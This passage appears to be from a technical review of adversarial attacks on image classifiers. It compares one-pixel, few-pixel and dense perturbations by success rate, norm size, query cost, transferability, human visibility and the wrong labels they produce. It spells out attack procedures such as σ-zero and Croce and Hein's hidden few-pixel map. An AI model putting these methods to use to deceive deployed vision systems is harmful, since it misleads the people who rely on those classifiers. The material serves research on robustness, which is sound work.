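#### The search method can reverse the ranking

Before the main experiment, Kotyan and Vargas tried both attacks with CMA-ES and with differential evolution, the method behind the original one-pixel attack. On ResNet at level 1, differential evolution succeeded on 24% of images with the one-pixel attack and 5% with the dense attack. CMA-ES succeeded on 12% with the one-pixel attack and 33% with the dense attack. The images, network and budgets were the same, so changing the search method changed which attack succeeded more often.

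The difference was even larger on CapsNet, where the dense attack at level 10 succeeded on 23% of images with differential evolution and 97% with CMA-ES. Differential evolution did worse even though its settings allowed 3,072 candidates in each of 100 generations, nearly eight times the allowance for CMA-ES. Kotyan and Vargas suggest that it lets some of the attack's 3,072 numbers settle too early. They used CMA-ES for the main experiment, which was clearly right for the dense attack but may have understated the one-pixel attack's success rate. With the better method for each attack, the success rates on ResNet at level 1 would be 24% for one pixel and 33% for the dense attack.

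#### The comparison at equal L2 length

For the second set of images, the study also reports the mean L2 length of the perturbations on the 0 to 255 scale, shown in brackets in the table.

| Network | One pixel | Dense, level 1 | Dense, level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet | 20% (181) | 30% (39) | 92% (65) |
| DenseNet | 20% (179) | 38% (39) | 69% (54) |
| ResNet | 29% (192) | 43% (39) | 74% (53) |
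| Network in Network | 28% (185) | 23% (39) | 81% (72) |
| All convolutional | 24% (172) | 23% (39) | 72% (68) |
| CapsNet | 29% (178) | 13% (39) | 34% (71) |
| LeNet | 61% (192) | 47% (39) | 96% (63) |

At level 3, the dense attack succeeded more often than the one-pixel attack on every network, with perturbations only 28% to 40% as long. The lengths were closest on CapsNet, where the dense attack at level 10 succeeded on 97% of the images with a mean length of 185, while the one-pixel attack succeeded on 29% with a mean length of 178. Judged by perturbation length, the measure most often proposed as neutral, the dense attack is therefore much more effective, even without gradients.

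Kotyan and Vargas claim that their dense attack achieves results similar to the one-pixel attack with about 12% of the perturbation. At level 1, the success rates are similar, averaging 31% for the dense attack and 30% for the one-pixel attack over the seven networks. But the dense perturbations have 20% to 23% of the L2 length of the one-pixel perturbations, depending on the network. The 12% may come from comparing the maximum L2 lengths, which are 55.4 for the dense attack and 441.7 for the one-pixel attack, a ratio of 12.5%. This is only a guess, because the paper gives the one-pixel maximum as 765, which is actually its L1 size. The dense attack still has a large advantage, since it succeeds about as often with roughly a fifth of the L2 length.

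The study's comparison with white-box attacks is less reliable. PGD with a budget of 8 succeeded on only 52% of images for DenseNet and 55% for ResNet. On six of the seven networks, the black-box dense attack succeeded more often at level 3 than PGD did at 8. Every perturbation that stays within 3 also stays within 8, so PGD must have missed many that would have worked. Salvatore and colleagues found that a set of strong attacks with a budget of 8 reduces a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to zero. The result is therefore better evidence that the PGD run was weak than that black-box search outperforms gradients.

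#### Whole curves and individual images

Kotyan and Vargas also raised the levels as far as 127 and measured the area associated with each success curve. Dividing the area by the 100 images gives roughly the average level at which an image fell. For WideResNet, this is 4.3 pixels for the few-pixel attack and a change of 1.4 per feature for the dense one. For CapsNet, it is about 25 pixels and a change of 4. (Twelve of the CapsNet images resisted even 127 pixels, so 25 is an underestimate.)

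These areas can be used to rank networks under one attack, but not to rank the attacks themselves. A network's resistance to one attack is a poor guide to its resistance to the other. CapsNet was by far the hardest network to fool by changing a few pixels, but only the fourth hardest to fool by changing every pixel a little. The all convolutional network was the hardest to fool with that dense attack.

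The two attacks also fool partly different images. On ResNet at level 10, the few-pixel attack succeeded on 85% of images and the dense attack on 83%, but about 17% of the images were fooled by only one of the two. Using both would therefore have fooled about 92%. Kotyan and Vargas argue from this that networks should be tested against both kinds of attack, which seems right. But if the two attacks' successes were independent, about 27% of the images would have been fooled by only one, so many images are evidently easy or hard for both, presumably because of their margins. Some of the 17% may also be due to chance, since two runs of the same random search can succeed on different images.

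### Few-pixel attacks since 2024

Newer white-box attacks need fewer changes than earlier ones to succeed almost every time, though seldom as few as one pixel. Studies of these attacks mostly search until the label changes and report how many features or pixels that took, whereas the one-pixel studies fix the number of pixels and measure the success rate.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, make the number of changed features something that gradients can reduce. The ordinary count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a feature changes at all, so its gradient is useless. They replace it with a smooth count in which a change of δ, on a scale from 0 to 1, contributes δ² / (δ² + 0.001). A change of half the range counts as 0.996 of a feature, while a hundredth of the range counts as only 0.09. The attack then goes as follows:

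1. Compute the gradient of the smooth count plus a penalty that applies while the label is still correct and grows with the margin.
2. Scale the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, take a step against it, and clip the image to the valid range.
3. Cancel every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3 of the range.
4. If the label is now wrong, raise the threshold so that fewer changes survive. If it is still correct, lower the threshold.
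5. Repeat up to 1,000 times with shrinking steps, and keep the successful perturbation with the fewest changes.

Step 3 is essential because, without it, the smooth count leads the attack to change every feature a little, making it a dense attack again.

On 1,000 ImageNet images and an undefended ResNet-18, the attack needed to change a median of five features. It succeeded within 24 features on 82.6% of images and within 100, less than 0.1% of the input, on 99.7%. These results appear to include images that the network already mislabelled, counted as successes that needed no changes. If ResNet-18 mislabelled about 30% of the images, as is typical, only about 29% of the correctly labelled images needed five features or fewer, and about 75% needed 24 or fewer.

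*Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2025) starts from a dense attack, iterated FGSM with a limit of 4 out of 255. It gives each feature's change a weight, then trains the weights so that as many as possible fall to zero while the label stays wrong. The remaining changes keep their direction but can grow much larger, up to the feature's distance from the nearer end of its range, so a feature with a value of 100 can move by at most 100. The attack's success supports the one-scale view, because it shows that a few of the dense attack's changes, made larger, can replace the rest.

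Their attack fooled ResNet-18 on all CIFAR-10 images with an average of 44 changes, and VGG-16 on all ImageNet images with an average of 57. The paper calls these changes pixels, but its percentages (1.45% and 0.04%) match a count of features, the three color values that make up each pixel. Forty-four features could lie in as few as 15 pixels or as many as 44.

In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) describe an attack called ATOS. It also uses a smooth count, but it counts pixels directly by treating each pixel's three colour values as one group, so changing all three adds no more to the count than changing one. The count starts very smooth and becomes sharper over ten stages of 200 gradient steps each.

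| Images and network | Average pixels changed | Average features changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 6 | 18 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 98 | 256 |
| ImageNet, ViT-s16 (a transformer) | 211 | 605 |

A version that counts features instead of pixels needed to change only 141 features on ResNet152, but they were spread over 131 pixels. Which perturbation is smaller therefore depends on whether features or pixels are counted. On the transformer, an older attack did better than ATOS, needing 142 pixels and succeeding on 99.9% of images.

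The attack had a 100% success rate on all three networks, but not with fixed settings. When the attack failed on an image, Heshmati and colleagues relaxed its settings and tried again, as they did for the rival methods. The 100% rate is not directly comparable with a one-pixel success rate of 35%, because the newer attack changed an average of six pixels per image and was tested on different networks.

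Penalising large changes made ATOS alter more pixels, as the linear approximation predicts. When the largest change averaged about 8 out of 255, fooling the small CIFAR-10 network took 48 pixels instead of 6. On ResNet152, when the largest change was about 5, it took 739 pixels instead of 98.

#### One pixel on more accurate networks

The original one-pixel results came from networks with accuracies of about 85% to 88%. WideResNet, DenseNet and ResNet, as trained by Kotyan and Vargas, reached 93% to 95%. One pixel fooled them on 9% to 12% of the first set of images and 20% to 29% of the second. It fooled LeNet, which had an accuracy of 74%, on about 60%. More accurate networks seem to resist the attack more often, but accuracy isn't the only factor, because one pixel also fooled the all convolutional network on only 11% of the first set.

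Lin and colleagues also include the one-pixel attack in their comparison, with success rates of 35.2% for CIFAR-10 and 20.5% for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 rate is identical to the one Su and colleagues obtained for Network in Network, so it may repeat that result, even though the newer comparison uses ResNet-18. The ImageNet entry lists three changes instead of one, probably the three colour values of a single pixel. If so, changing one pixel fooled VGG-16 on about a fifth of the images, slightly more often than it had fooled AlexNet.

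### Gradients, queries and image size

Attacks that use gradients need far fewer passes through the network. FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass, and 20 steps of PGD need 20 of each. For their one-pixel attack, which doesn't use gradients, Su and colleagues report an average of 12,400 to 20,000 queries per image for their three CIFAR-10 networks and 25,600 for AlexNet.

Failures add to the number of queries a one-pixel attack needs, because a search that finds nothing runs to its query limit. With 40,000 candidates per image and a success rate of 11%, as on WideResNet, an attacker would spend about 320,000 queries on failed images for each one that works. A service that limits or charges for queries would make this impractical long before it stopped a dense attack that uses a gradient from another model.

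Allowing more pixels makes a black-box attack cheaper as well as more successful. The greedy local search changed about 33 pixels at five per round, so it typically finished within about seven rounds, or at most a few thousand queries. The difference is clearer in a test by Cinà and colleagues that includes Sparse-RS, a black-box random search. On the undefended ImageNet ResNet-18, with up to 100 features, Sparse-RS succeeded on 89.3% of images with an average of about 390 queries. Their own white-box attack succeeded on 99.7%, with about 190 passes through the network, counting both directions. Gradients still help, but at this budget their absence costs the attacker hundreds of queries rather than tens of thousands. (Images that the network mislabels from the start probably lower both averages.)

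Attacks on larger images need more computation, queries or memory, depending on the method. A white-box dense attack takes the same number of passes at any image size, but each pass takes more computation. Estimating the gradient from the outputs, at two queries per feature, takes 301,056 queries for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, 49 times as many as for a CIFAR-10 image. Standard CMA-ES scales even worse because it tracks how every pair of features varies together, which requires a table of about 9.4 million entries for the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image and 23 billion for the ImageNet image.

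A one-pixel search always involves five numbers, whatever the image size, which is its practical advantage because black-box searches generally work better with few numbers than with thousands. But a larger image has more positions to try, and each pixel is a smaller part of it, which may be why the attack succeeded less often on AlexNet.

### Transfer between networks

An attack built on a substitute network costs only a single query to the real target, provided that the altered image transfers.

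Kotyan and Vargas attacked networks using 100 original images, then tested the altered images on the other networks. How well the images transferred depended mostly on the pair of networks rather than the type of attack, but few-pixel images generally transferred less well than dense ones. They infer that exact pixel positions are more specific to one network than small changes across the whole image. This is plausible, because a few pixels chosen to fool one network may have little effect on another, while thousands of small changes can still work if their combined effect favors a wrong answer.

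Lin and colleagues report much better transfer for their few-pixel attack. Images made to fool VGG-19 also fooled the closely related VGG-16 in 99.1% of cases, ResNet-101 in 63.3% and ResNet-152 in 55.1%. In one example, a dense attack on VGG-16 changed 150,523 features and their attack changed 4. Both made VGG-19 give the same wrong label, "mink", with about 98% probability. A rival black-box attack changed 425 features and failed to transfer.

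Their success may come from the dense perturbation that the attack starts with, since dense perturbations tend to transfer well. The study doesn't measure this directly, because apart from such examples it compares few-pixel attacks only with one another. Some of the competing attacks also probably performed below their potential. GreedyFool, for example, succeeded on only 19.2% of images even against the network it was designed to fool.

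Even with transfer, few-pixel attacks take longer to compute than dense ones. Lin and colleagues' few-pixel attack took 4.6 seconds per ImageNet image on VGG-16 and 27.5 seconds on ResNet-152. In the "mink" example, the dense attack took about half a second and theirs took nearly four. Other few-pixel attacks were slower, and one took more than eight minutes per image on VGG-16.

### Changing a property of the whole image

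Attacks that change an image's brightness, hue or rotation don't fit the contrast between dense and one-pixel attacks. The attacker sets one number, such as an angle, but almost every feature in the image changes. Kotyan and Vargas leave translation and rotation out of their assessment because these attacks move the picture instead of altering its pixel values one by one.

Brightening an image by adding 8 to every feature is the same size of change as an FGSM step of 8 by all four measures, if no value reaches 255. But brightening changes every feature in the same direction, so if the weights have mixed signs, most of the effects cancel, as they do with random noise.

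Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can swap dark and bright values along every edge. This exceeds both a small L∞ limit and a limit of a few pixels, although anyone would still recognise the object. Any norm budget large enough to allow such a rotation would also allow far more destructive changes.

These attacks are easy to search because they have few numbers to set. An attacker could try every whole-degree rotation from −30° to 30° with 61 queries. Changing brightness, hue and rotation together, with 61 settings for each, gives 226,981 combinations. The best combination can't do worse than the best single change, because the attacker can leave the other two properties alone, but finding it takes a search method rather than trying every setting in turn.

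## Which changes people can see

Researchers often describe the images from both kinds of attack as nearly identical to the originals. A dense change covers the whole image but may be too faint to notice, while a one-pixel change may be too small to notice even if the pixel's colour changes completely. Modas shows three versions of a photograph, altered by a sparse, an L2 and an L∞ perturbation, and calls them all hardly distinguishable for a human observer. That is one researcher's judgement, and the claims about dense and one-pixel changes both need testing on viewers who don't already know where to look.

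Noticing a change is also different from failing to recognise the image, a distinction Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) draw in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They call a change perceptual if a person can't tell the altered image from the original. An unrestricted change may be obvious, like a sticker on a road sign, as long as people still give the image its correct label. A person could easily notice a white dot on a cat's ear and still recognise the cat, which would make the change unrestricted but not perceptual.

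### Why no norm measures visibility

Whether people notice a perturbation depends on where its changes lie and on the image underneath. The L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms don't measure either of these. If an attacker shuffled the changes among the pixels, all four norms would stay the same.

Suppose an attacker raises all three features of one pixel from 180 to 255. In a clear sky, where the neighbouring values are all close to 180, this makes a white dot on a plain background. In gravel, where the neighbouring values range from 40 to 240, it adds one more bright speck. Each feature changes by 75 in both cases, so the two perturbations have the same size under every norm.

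The visibility of a dense change also depends on how it affects neighbouring pixels. Adding 8 to every feature makes the picture slightly brighter but preserves the differences between neighbours, so a viewer who hasn't seen the original would find the change hard to notice. If the attacker adds 8 to some features and subtracts 8 from others, as FGSM usually does, two neighbours that were equal can end up 16 apart. This can make a sky look grainy, though the same grain may be hard to see in fur or grass.

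Resolution affects the two attacks differently. When an image is displayed 10 cm wide, one pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph is a square about 3 mm across, which is easy to see on a plain background, while one pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph is less than half a millimetre across. The grain from a dense attack also gets finer as resolution rises, and from far enough away the eye blends neighbouring pixels. But the change still covers the whole picture, so a viewer has many places to spot it.

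A single limit for the whole image has to be small enough for its smoothest part. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a limit on the change to each feature has to be very small to hide changes in an area like the sky, where almost any variation shows. The same limit is stricter than necessary for a textured area like gravel.

### Limits that keep an image recognisable

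Kotyan and Vargas argue that limits in some norms can at least keep an image recognisable. They use L0 and L∞ limits to exclude what they call false adversarial samples, altered images that even a person can no longer identify. An L0 limit leaves most pixels untouched, and an L∞ limit keeps every pixel near its original colour. In their view, an L1 or L2 limit can't exclude these samples, because it restricts the total change but not how an attack distributes it.

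Their evidence is a single constructed example, an unrecognisable picture whose L2 distance from the original is 356. They compare this with 765, which they mistakenly give as the largest L2 distance a one-pixel change can produce. That figure is the largest L1 distance, and the correct L2 maximum is 441.7. Since 356 is below this too, an L2 limit loose enough to allow every one-pixel change to a CIFAR-10 image also allows some images that nobody can recognise.

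A pale grey bird might cover 41% of a CIFAR-10 image and differ from the grey sky behind it by 10 levels in every feature. Painting over the bird with the colour of the sky would be a change with an L2 length of about 356.

An L1 limit doesn't have the same problem in this example. If a perturbation has an L2 length of 356 and an L1 size of at most 765, the largest possible change to one pixel, its effective support is at most 4.6. Nearly all of the change must then lie in about as many features as two pixels contain, which would hardly make a photograph unrecognisable. An L1 limit would allow that much damage only if it were far above 765. Painting over the grey bird, for instance, has an L1 size of more than 12,000.

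An L∞ limit of 10 also allows the attacker to erase the bird, which is a problem for the other half of the argument. The attacker could even remove a difference of 20 between the bird and the sky by shifting the pixel values of each by 10 towards the other. At 127, the highest level that Kotyan and Vargas tested, an attacker can turn any photograph into an almost uniform grey. L0 limits have similar exceptions. On a small handwritten digit, about ten well-placed white pixels could close the top of an open 4 and make it a 9.

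Kotyan and Vargas say that the limit must be low enough, and their claim depends mostly on this condition. Their explanation for why L0 and L∞ are safer is less convincing. They write that L0 carries spatial information because it comes from the set of changed pixels. But L0 is only the number of pixels in that set, and leaves out the positions the set records. Ten changed pixels scattered over a lawn have the same L0 as ten that close a gap in a digit.

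The choice of L0 and L∞ is still reasonable for small budgets on ordinary photographs. Changing ten pixels can produce an L2 length of up to 1,397, and changing every feature by 10 produces one of 554. Both changes are longer than the one in the unrecognisable example, yet most photographs would remain easy to recognise after either. L2 length is therefore a poor guide to whether an image is still recognisable, though a small L0 or L∞ budget doesn't guarantee that it is.

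### Hiding a few-pixel change

If pixels stand out because they contrast with their neighbours, an attacker can choose places where the contrast won't show. Croce and Hein start with a black-box attack, CornerSearch, that doesn't limit changes to such places. It tries each pixel in the eight colours made by setting red, green and blue to 0 or 255, and ranks the changes by how much they favour a wrong class. If no single change is enough to change the label, it tries random combinations, drawn mostly from the top of the list, and gradually increases the number of pixels until the label changes. On one ImageNet photograph it changed only 0.04% of the pixels, about 20, but they are clearly visible.

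Changes can still be visible when each is capped at the same small amount. In the same photograph, an attack with such a cap changed 2.7% of the pixels, about 1,350, and these too are clearly visible. In other examples, with caps of about 13 levels for ImageNet and 25 for CIFAR-10, some altered pixels differ in colour from their surroundings and others lie in a uniform background.

The remedy that Croce and Hein propose is a map of how much the image varies around each pixel, with its own limit for each feature. They compute it on a scale from 0 to 1:

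1. Take a colour value with the values to its left and right, and compute the standard deviation of the three.
2. Do the same with the values above and below it.
3. Keep the smaller of the two standard deviations and take its square root. Call the result σ.
4. For each pixel, choose one number λ between −κ and κ, where κ sets the overall strength of the attack. Multiply each of the pixel's three colour values by 1 + λσ, using that colour's own σ.

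Croce and Hein used κ = 0.4 on CIFAR-10. With that value, a feature of 128 whose smaller standard deviation is 0.09 has a σ of 0.3, so it can change by up to 12%, or about 15 levels. If the standard deviation is only 0.01, σ is 0.1 and the limit is about 5 levels. Taking the square root allows larger changes in fairly smooth areas than using the standard deviation itself would, but a feature whose standard deviation is zero still can't change at all.

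Step 3 keeps the smaller deviation to protect horizontal and vertical edges. Where a dark door frame meets a white wall, the values differ sharply from left to right but not from top to bottom. The smaller deviation is therefore zero, and the attack cannot change those pixels. A change there would break a straight line, which people spot easily even when the new colour resembles a neighbour's. Diagonal edges vary in both directions, so the attack can still change pixels there.

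Using one λ for all three colours makes the pixel lighter or darker without changing its hue much. A feature with a value of 0 stays at 0 because the attack only multiplies. For grey-scale images, which have no hue to preserve, Croce and Hein add or subtract up to κσ instead.

With the map, the attack changed 2.7% of the pixels in the photograph, the same share as with the uniform cap, but the changes are hard to find even in an enlarged view. The difference in visibility must therefore come from where the changes lie and how large each one is. Croce and Hein rely on example images rather than a test on viewers, and examples can't establish how often people would notice the changes.

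Hiding the changes makes the attack considerably weaker. On a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of about 88%, CornerSearch reduced accuracy to 2.2% by changing up to ten pixels. With the map and up to 100 pixels, it reduced accuracy only to 52.4%. A version that follows gradients (σ-PGD) reduced accuracy to 27.6%, but its changes were easier to see. It always used all 100 pixels, and it sometimes lightened one pixel while darkening the next, which creates the contrast the map is meant to prevent. Lowering κ from 0.4 to 0.25 made those changes less visible but also made the attack less successful.

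The map would restrict a one-pixel attack much more. The successful one-pixel attacks on the Kaggle images changed colour values by about half the range on average, while the examples above allow changes of 5 or 15 levels. An attacker who needs such a large change can still look for a pixel in a busy area, but the network may not be sensitive to that pixel.

### How people judged dense changes

Few papers on dense attacks test their budgets on viewers. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online and showed each of them ten photographs of birds, 224 pixels per side, in five versions: the original and copies with every feature changed by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 out of 255. Participants first saw an original beside a copy at 8, and another original beside a copy at 1, so they knew what to look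 for and how faint it could be. They then judged the 50 pictures one at a time, saying whether each was perturbed.

People almost always missed the copies with changes of 1, but they identified most of those with changes of 4 and over 80% of those with changes of 8. Four in five pictures were perturbed, so people could have scored well by always answering "perturbed", but they would then have caught the copies with changes of 1 too. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that changes of 8, the usual budget for dense attacks, may be too easy to notice for an attack to count as truly successful.

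An attacker often doesn't need a limit as high as 8. On the bird photographs, strong attacks with a limit of 1 cut the accuracy of an undefended ResNet50 from 73.72% to 0.15%. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of an undefended ResNet18 fell from 91.67% to 39.15% with a limit of 1 and to 6.46% with a limit of 2. Larger images seem to need smaller changes, as the accumulation argument predicts, although the networks and tasks also differed. The claim that dense changes can escape notice is well supported for photographs of this size and undefended networks.

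Laidlaw and colleagues instead showed online participants an image for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another image for one second, then asked whether the two images were the same. In most pairs, one image was an ImageNet photograph and the other was an attacked copy. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so a rate near 4% for attacked pairs means that people noticed almost nothing. The study collected about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs.

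The newest of these studies, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested dense attacks on models that describe pictures in words, and also tested whether people could spot the altered pictures. Participants saw 25 original and 25 attacked images in random order and had to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". With a limit of 16, they correctly identified 42% of the attacked images and 98% of the originals. With a limit of 8, the figures were 27.4% and 93.1%.

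The table compares how often people noticed a dense change in the three studies.

| Largest change per feature | Birds, one picture at a time | Pairs, same or different | Half originals, one picture at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | poor detection | 7% | not tested |
| 4 | a majority | 11% | not tested |
| 8 | over 80% | 39% | 27.4% |
| 16 | not tested | not tested | 42% |

No single number of levels marks the point where people start to notice a change. At a limit of 8, the results range from about a quarter to more than four fifths, probably in large part because the tasks differed. Participants in the bird study saw five versions of the same photograph, so they could learn what the original looked like, and bird photographs often have smooth, blurred backgrounds. In the paired study, people had one second to look at each image. The attacks also differed, and Laidlaw and colleagues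 made their images against classifiers already trained to resist attacks, which can change how a perturbation looks.

In a second experiment by Zhao and colleagues, four dense attacks with the same L∞ limit of 16 differed widely in how visible their changes were. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack. The researchers told them that exactly half the images were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. Participants picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 32% from M-Attack-V2 and 30% from M-Attack. Because all 40 images were perturbed and participants had to pick 20, the four rates had to average 50% however visible the changes were. The rates therefore rank the attacks against each other but don't measure how often people would notice the changes in ordinary use.

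Participants in all three studies knew they were looking for changes. Someone with no reason to suspect any would presumably notice fewer, and would rarely have the original for comparison.

### Comparing attacks at equal visibility

Laidlaw and colleagues measured what people notice, so they could compare attacks that are about equally visible. They tested seven attacks, each at a small, medium and large limit. The table gives the medium and large results for six of them. "Noticed" is the share of pairs that people called different, and "mislabelled" is the share of images that a classifier got wrong under attack.

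| Attack | Noticed, medium | Mislabelled, medium | Noticed, large | Mislabelled, large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L∞, limits of 4 and 8 | 11% | 44.3% | 39% | 55.7% |
| L2, limits of 1,200 and 2,400 | 12% | 59.0% | 51% | 88.5% |
| Bending the image slightly | 17% | 34.7% | 37% | 55.4% |
| Shifting its colours | 42% | 30.8% | 75% | 71.1% |
| Perceptual gradient attack | 9% | 68.6% | 25% | 91.8% |
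| Perceptual penalty attack | 27% | 98.4% | 45% | 100.0% |

The two perceptual attacks limit a learned distance between images instead of a norm. Among the others, the L2 attack caused the most classifier errors relative to how often people noticed it. At the medium limit, people noticed the L2 and L∞ attacks about equally often, but the classifier mislabelled 59.0% of the images under the L2 attack and 44.3% under the L∞ attack.

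The comparison isn't perfectly even, because each attack faced a classifier trained to resist that attack. The rates also include images that the classifiers mislabelled without an attack, 24.7% for the L2-trained classifier and 18.3% for the L∞-trained one. Without those, the L2 attack succeeded on about 46% of the images and the L∞ attack on about 32%. L2 attacks concentrate their changes more than L∞ attacks, so a little concentration may help an attack without making it more visible. Concentrating the changes much further, into a few pixels, might still make them noticeable.

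Shifting colours was by far the easiest attack to notice at the large limit, even though it tends to keep neighbouring pixels alike. This fits the pairing in the experiment, since people who have just seen the original can compare the overall colour, while someone who sees only the altered photograph has no reference. A stray white pixel may be harder to spot in this task than in a longer look at one image because, although it contrasts with its neighbours, it is easy to miss in one second.

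### A distance based on a network's responses

The two perceptual attacks use LPIPS, which Laidlaw and colleagues compute as follows:

1. Run both images through the network and keep the outputs of several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of outputs to an L2 length of 1.
3. Divide each layer's outputs by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
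4. Join all the outputs into one long list per image, and take the L2 distance between the two lists.

LPIPS compares a neural network's internal responses to two images. These responses can be similar even when every pixel differs slightly, but a change that looks like a new edge or texture produces different ones. When Laidlaw and colleagues computed LPIPS with AlexNet, its correlation with how often people noticed an attack was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. Even an untrained network matched people's judgements better than plain L2 distance, so part of the advantage comes from comparing patterns instead of individual pixels.

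The correlation of 0.94 is between averages for whole attacks, so LPIPS could rank attacks well and still be inaccurate for a particular photograph, such as one with a large area of clear sky. Averages usually correlate more strongly than individual cases because errors in opposite directions cancel.

LPIPS is an even less certain guide to visibility for few-pixel attacks. None of the seven attacks in the study changed only a few pixels, so the study didn't directly test whether the correlation holds for isolated dots. Step 3 effectively averages differences over the whole layer, and a single pixel affects only a small part of the early layers, though its effect can spread in later ones. LPIPS might therefore give a low distance to a white dot that anyone would see at once. For the same reason, the lower LPIPS distances that Shirian and colleagues measured when they capped their concentrated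 attacks suggest that the changes were less visible but can't confirm it.

None of these human studies showed people dense and few-pixel changes side by side, so we can't tell from them which is easier to see. They also used photographs much larger than those in CIFAR-10, the source of most one-pixel results. A fair test would apply both attacks to the same photographs at the same display size, include both smooth and textured scenes, and compare only images on which both attacks succeed. It would also need to show people both single images and pairs, because the task may favour one attack over the other.

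Researchers running such a test should also ask viewers what they think they have seen. Croce and Hein compare unrestricted few-pixel changes to failed pixels, or to dirt on a windscreen. A person might notice a bright dot and dismiss it as a camera fault, and the attack would still work. Grain across the whole picture could also pass for ordinary camera noise. Redgrave and Czajka expect human operators to trace most errors to the perturbation when its limit is 8, but their participants knew that some pictures were perturbed.

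## Which wrong labels each attack produces

An attack's success rate doesn't distinguish between a cat misclassified as a dog and a cat misclassified as a truck. If dense and one-pixel attacks push images across the same nearby class boundaries, they should produce mostly the same wrong labels, but if they exploit different weaknesses in a network, the labels should differ even on images that both attacks fool.

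### Recording which label replaces which

An original-target pair is the correct class of an image together with the wrong class that the attack produces, such as cat → dog. Researchers count the pairs in a table with a row for each correct class and a column for each wrong one, usually printed as a heat map whose colours show how often each pair occurred. CIFAR-10 has 90 possible pairs, while ImageNet has 999,000, which is too many for a readable table.

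The table is symmetric if cats become dogs about as often as dogs become cats. Either attack on a linear classifier should produce a nearly symmetric table. The weights that determine dog's lead over cat are the same as those for cat's lead over dog, with the signs reversed, so a change of a given size has the same effect in both directions. The two directions can differ only in the margins and in how far each feature can move. We therefore can't tell from a symmetric table which attack produced it.

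Another measure is the number of wrong classes an attacker can reach from one image. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it is more practical to measure where the wrong label ranked by score before the attack. The correct class ranks first if the network labels the original image correctly. If the wrong label ranked second or third, the attack only caused a mistake that the network was already close to making.

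### How the same image can get two different wrong labels

Suppose a linear classifier has 100 input features, each between 0 and 1 and starting at 0.2. The correct class scores 1.5 higher than each of two wrong classes, A and B. Raising any feature narrows both gaps, but by different amounts.

| | Class A | Class B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights relative to the correct class | 0.1 on all 100 features | 2 on one feature, 0.02 on the other 99 |
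| Gain from raising every feature by ε | 10ε | 3.98ε |
| Dense change needed, per feature | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Change needed in the best single feature | 15, which is impossible | 0.75 |

A dense attack produces the label A. When every feature has risen by 0.15, A has the same score as the correct class, while B is still about 0.9 behind. A single-feature attack produces the label B by raising the one influential feature from 0.2 to 0.95. It can never produce A, because changing a feature across its whole range gains A only 0.1. To produce A, an attacker has to raise 19 features to their maximum.

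The label can also change between the two extremes. The smallest L2 perturbation that reaches B has length 0.75, half of what A requires, so an L2 attack gives the same label as the single-feature attack. By Lyu and colleagues' formula for the best change under each norm, the easier target switches from A to B near p = 3 as p decreases. The two attacks can therefore produce different wrong labels and still be ends of one scale.

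The attacks produce different labels here because the rivals are equally far behind and differ only in how their influence is spread over the features. If A were only 0.05 behind, a single-feature attack would reach it before B, with a change of 0.5, and a dense attack would reach it with a very small change to each feature. Both attacks will therefore probably give the same wrong label when one rival is much closer than the rest, and differ mainly when several are about equally close.

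### One-pixel attacks and similar classes

In the heat maps of Su and colleagues, some pairs of original class and wrong label are far more common than others. Changing one pixel often made the classifier label a cat as a dog, but hardly ever as an automobile. They conclude that images of the same class are vulnerable in the same directions. The maps are also nearly symmetric, and if a class's images are easy to push into other classes, it is usually about as easy to push other images into that class.

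There are exceptions. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, ships often became airplanes, but airplanes rarely became ships. On the Kaggle set with Network in Network, ships were easy to turn into other classes, but other classes were hard to turn into ships. With the all convolutional network, deer was an exception. Su and colleagues suggest that the cause could be the shape of the border between two classes or how far typical images are from it. For example, if a network scores "ship" only slightly above "airplane" for images of ships, but scores "airplane" far above "ship" for images of airplanes, only the ships will be easy to turn into the other class.

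The exceptions differ from one network to another, and some may be due to chance. On the original test set, the targeted attacks on 300 images produced only about 96 to 162 successes per network, an average of one or two for each of the 90 pairs, so a few unusual ship images could make a pair look lopsided. The Kaggle maps are more reliable because they have about 9 to 12 successes per pair.

Su and colleagues report that changing one pixel could push a Kaggle image into an average of 1.9 wrong classes for the all convolutional network, 2.3 for Network in Network and 1.7 for VGG16. Their targeted success rates imply slightly lower averages. For example, a rate of 19.82% over nine attacks gives 1.8 successes. The table uses those rates throughout so that results can be compared across test sets and numbers of pixels. The last column leaves out images on which every attack failed.

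| Images and attack | Network | Wrong classes reached per image | Per image fooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original set, one pixel | All convolutional | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Original set, one pixel | Network in Network | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Original set, one pixel | VGG16 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Kaggle set, one pixel | All convolutional | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Kaggle set, one pixel | Network in Network | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Kaggle set, one pixel | VGG16 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
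| Kaggle set, three pixels | All convolutional | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Kaggle set, five pixels | Network uncertain | 4.0 | 4.6 |

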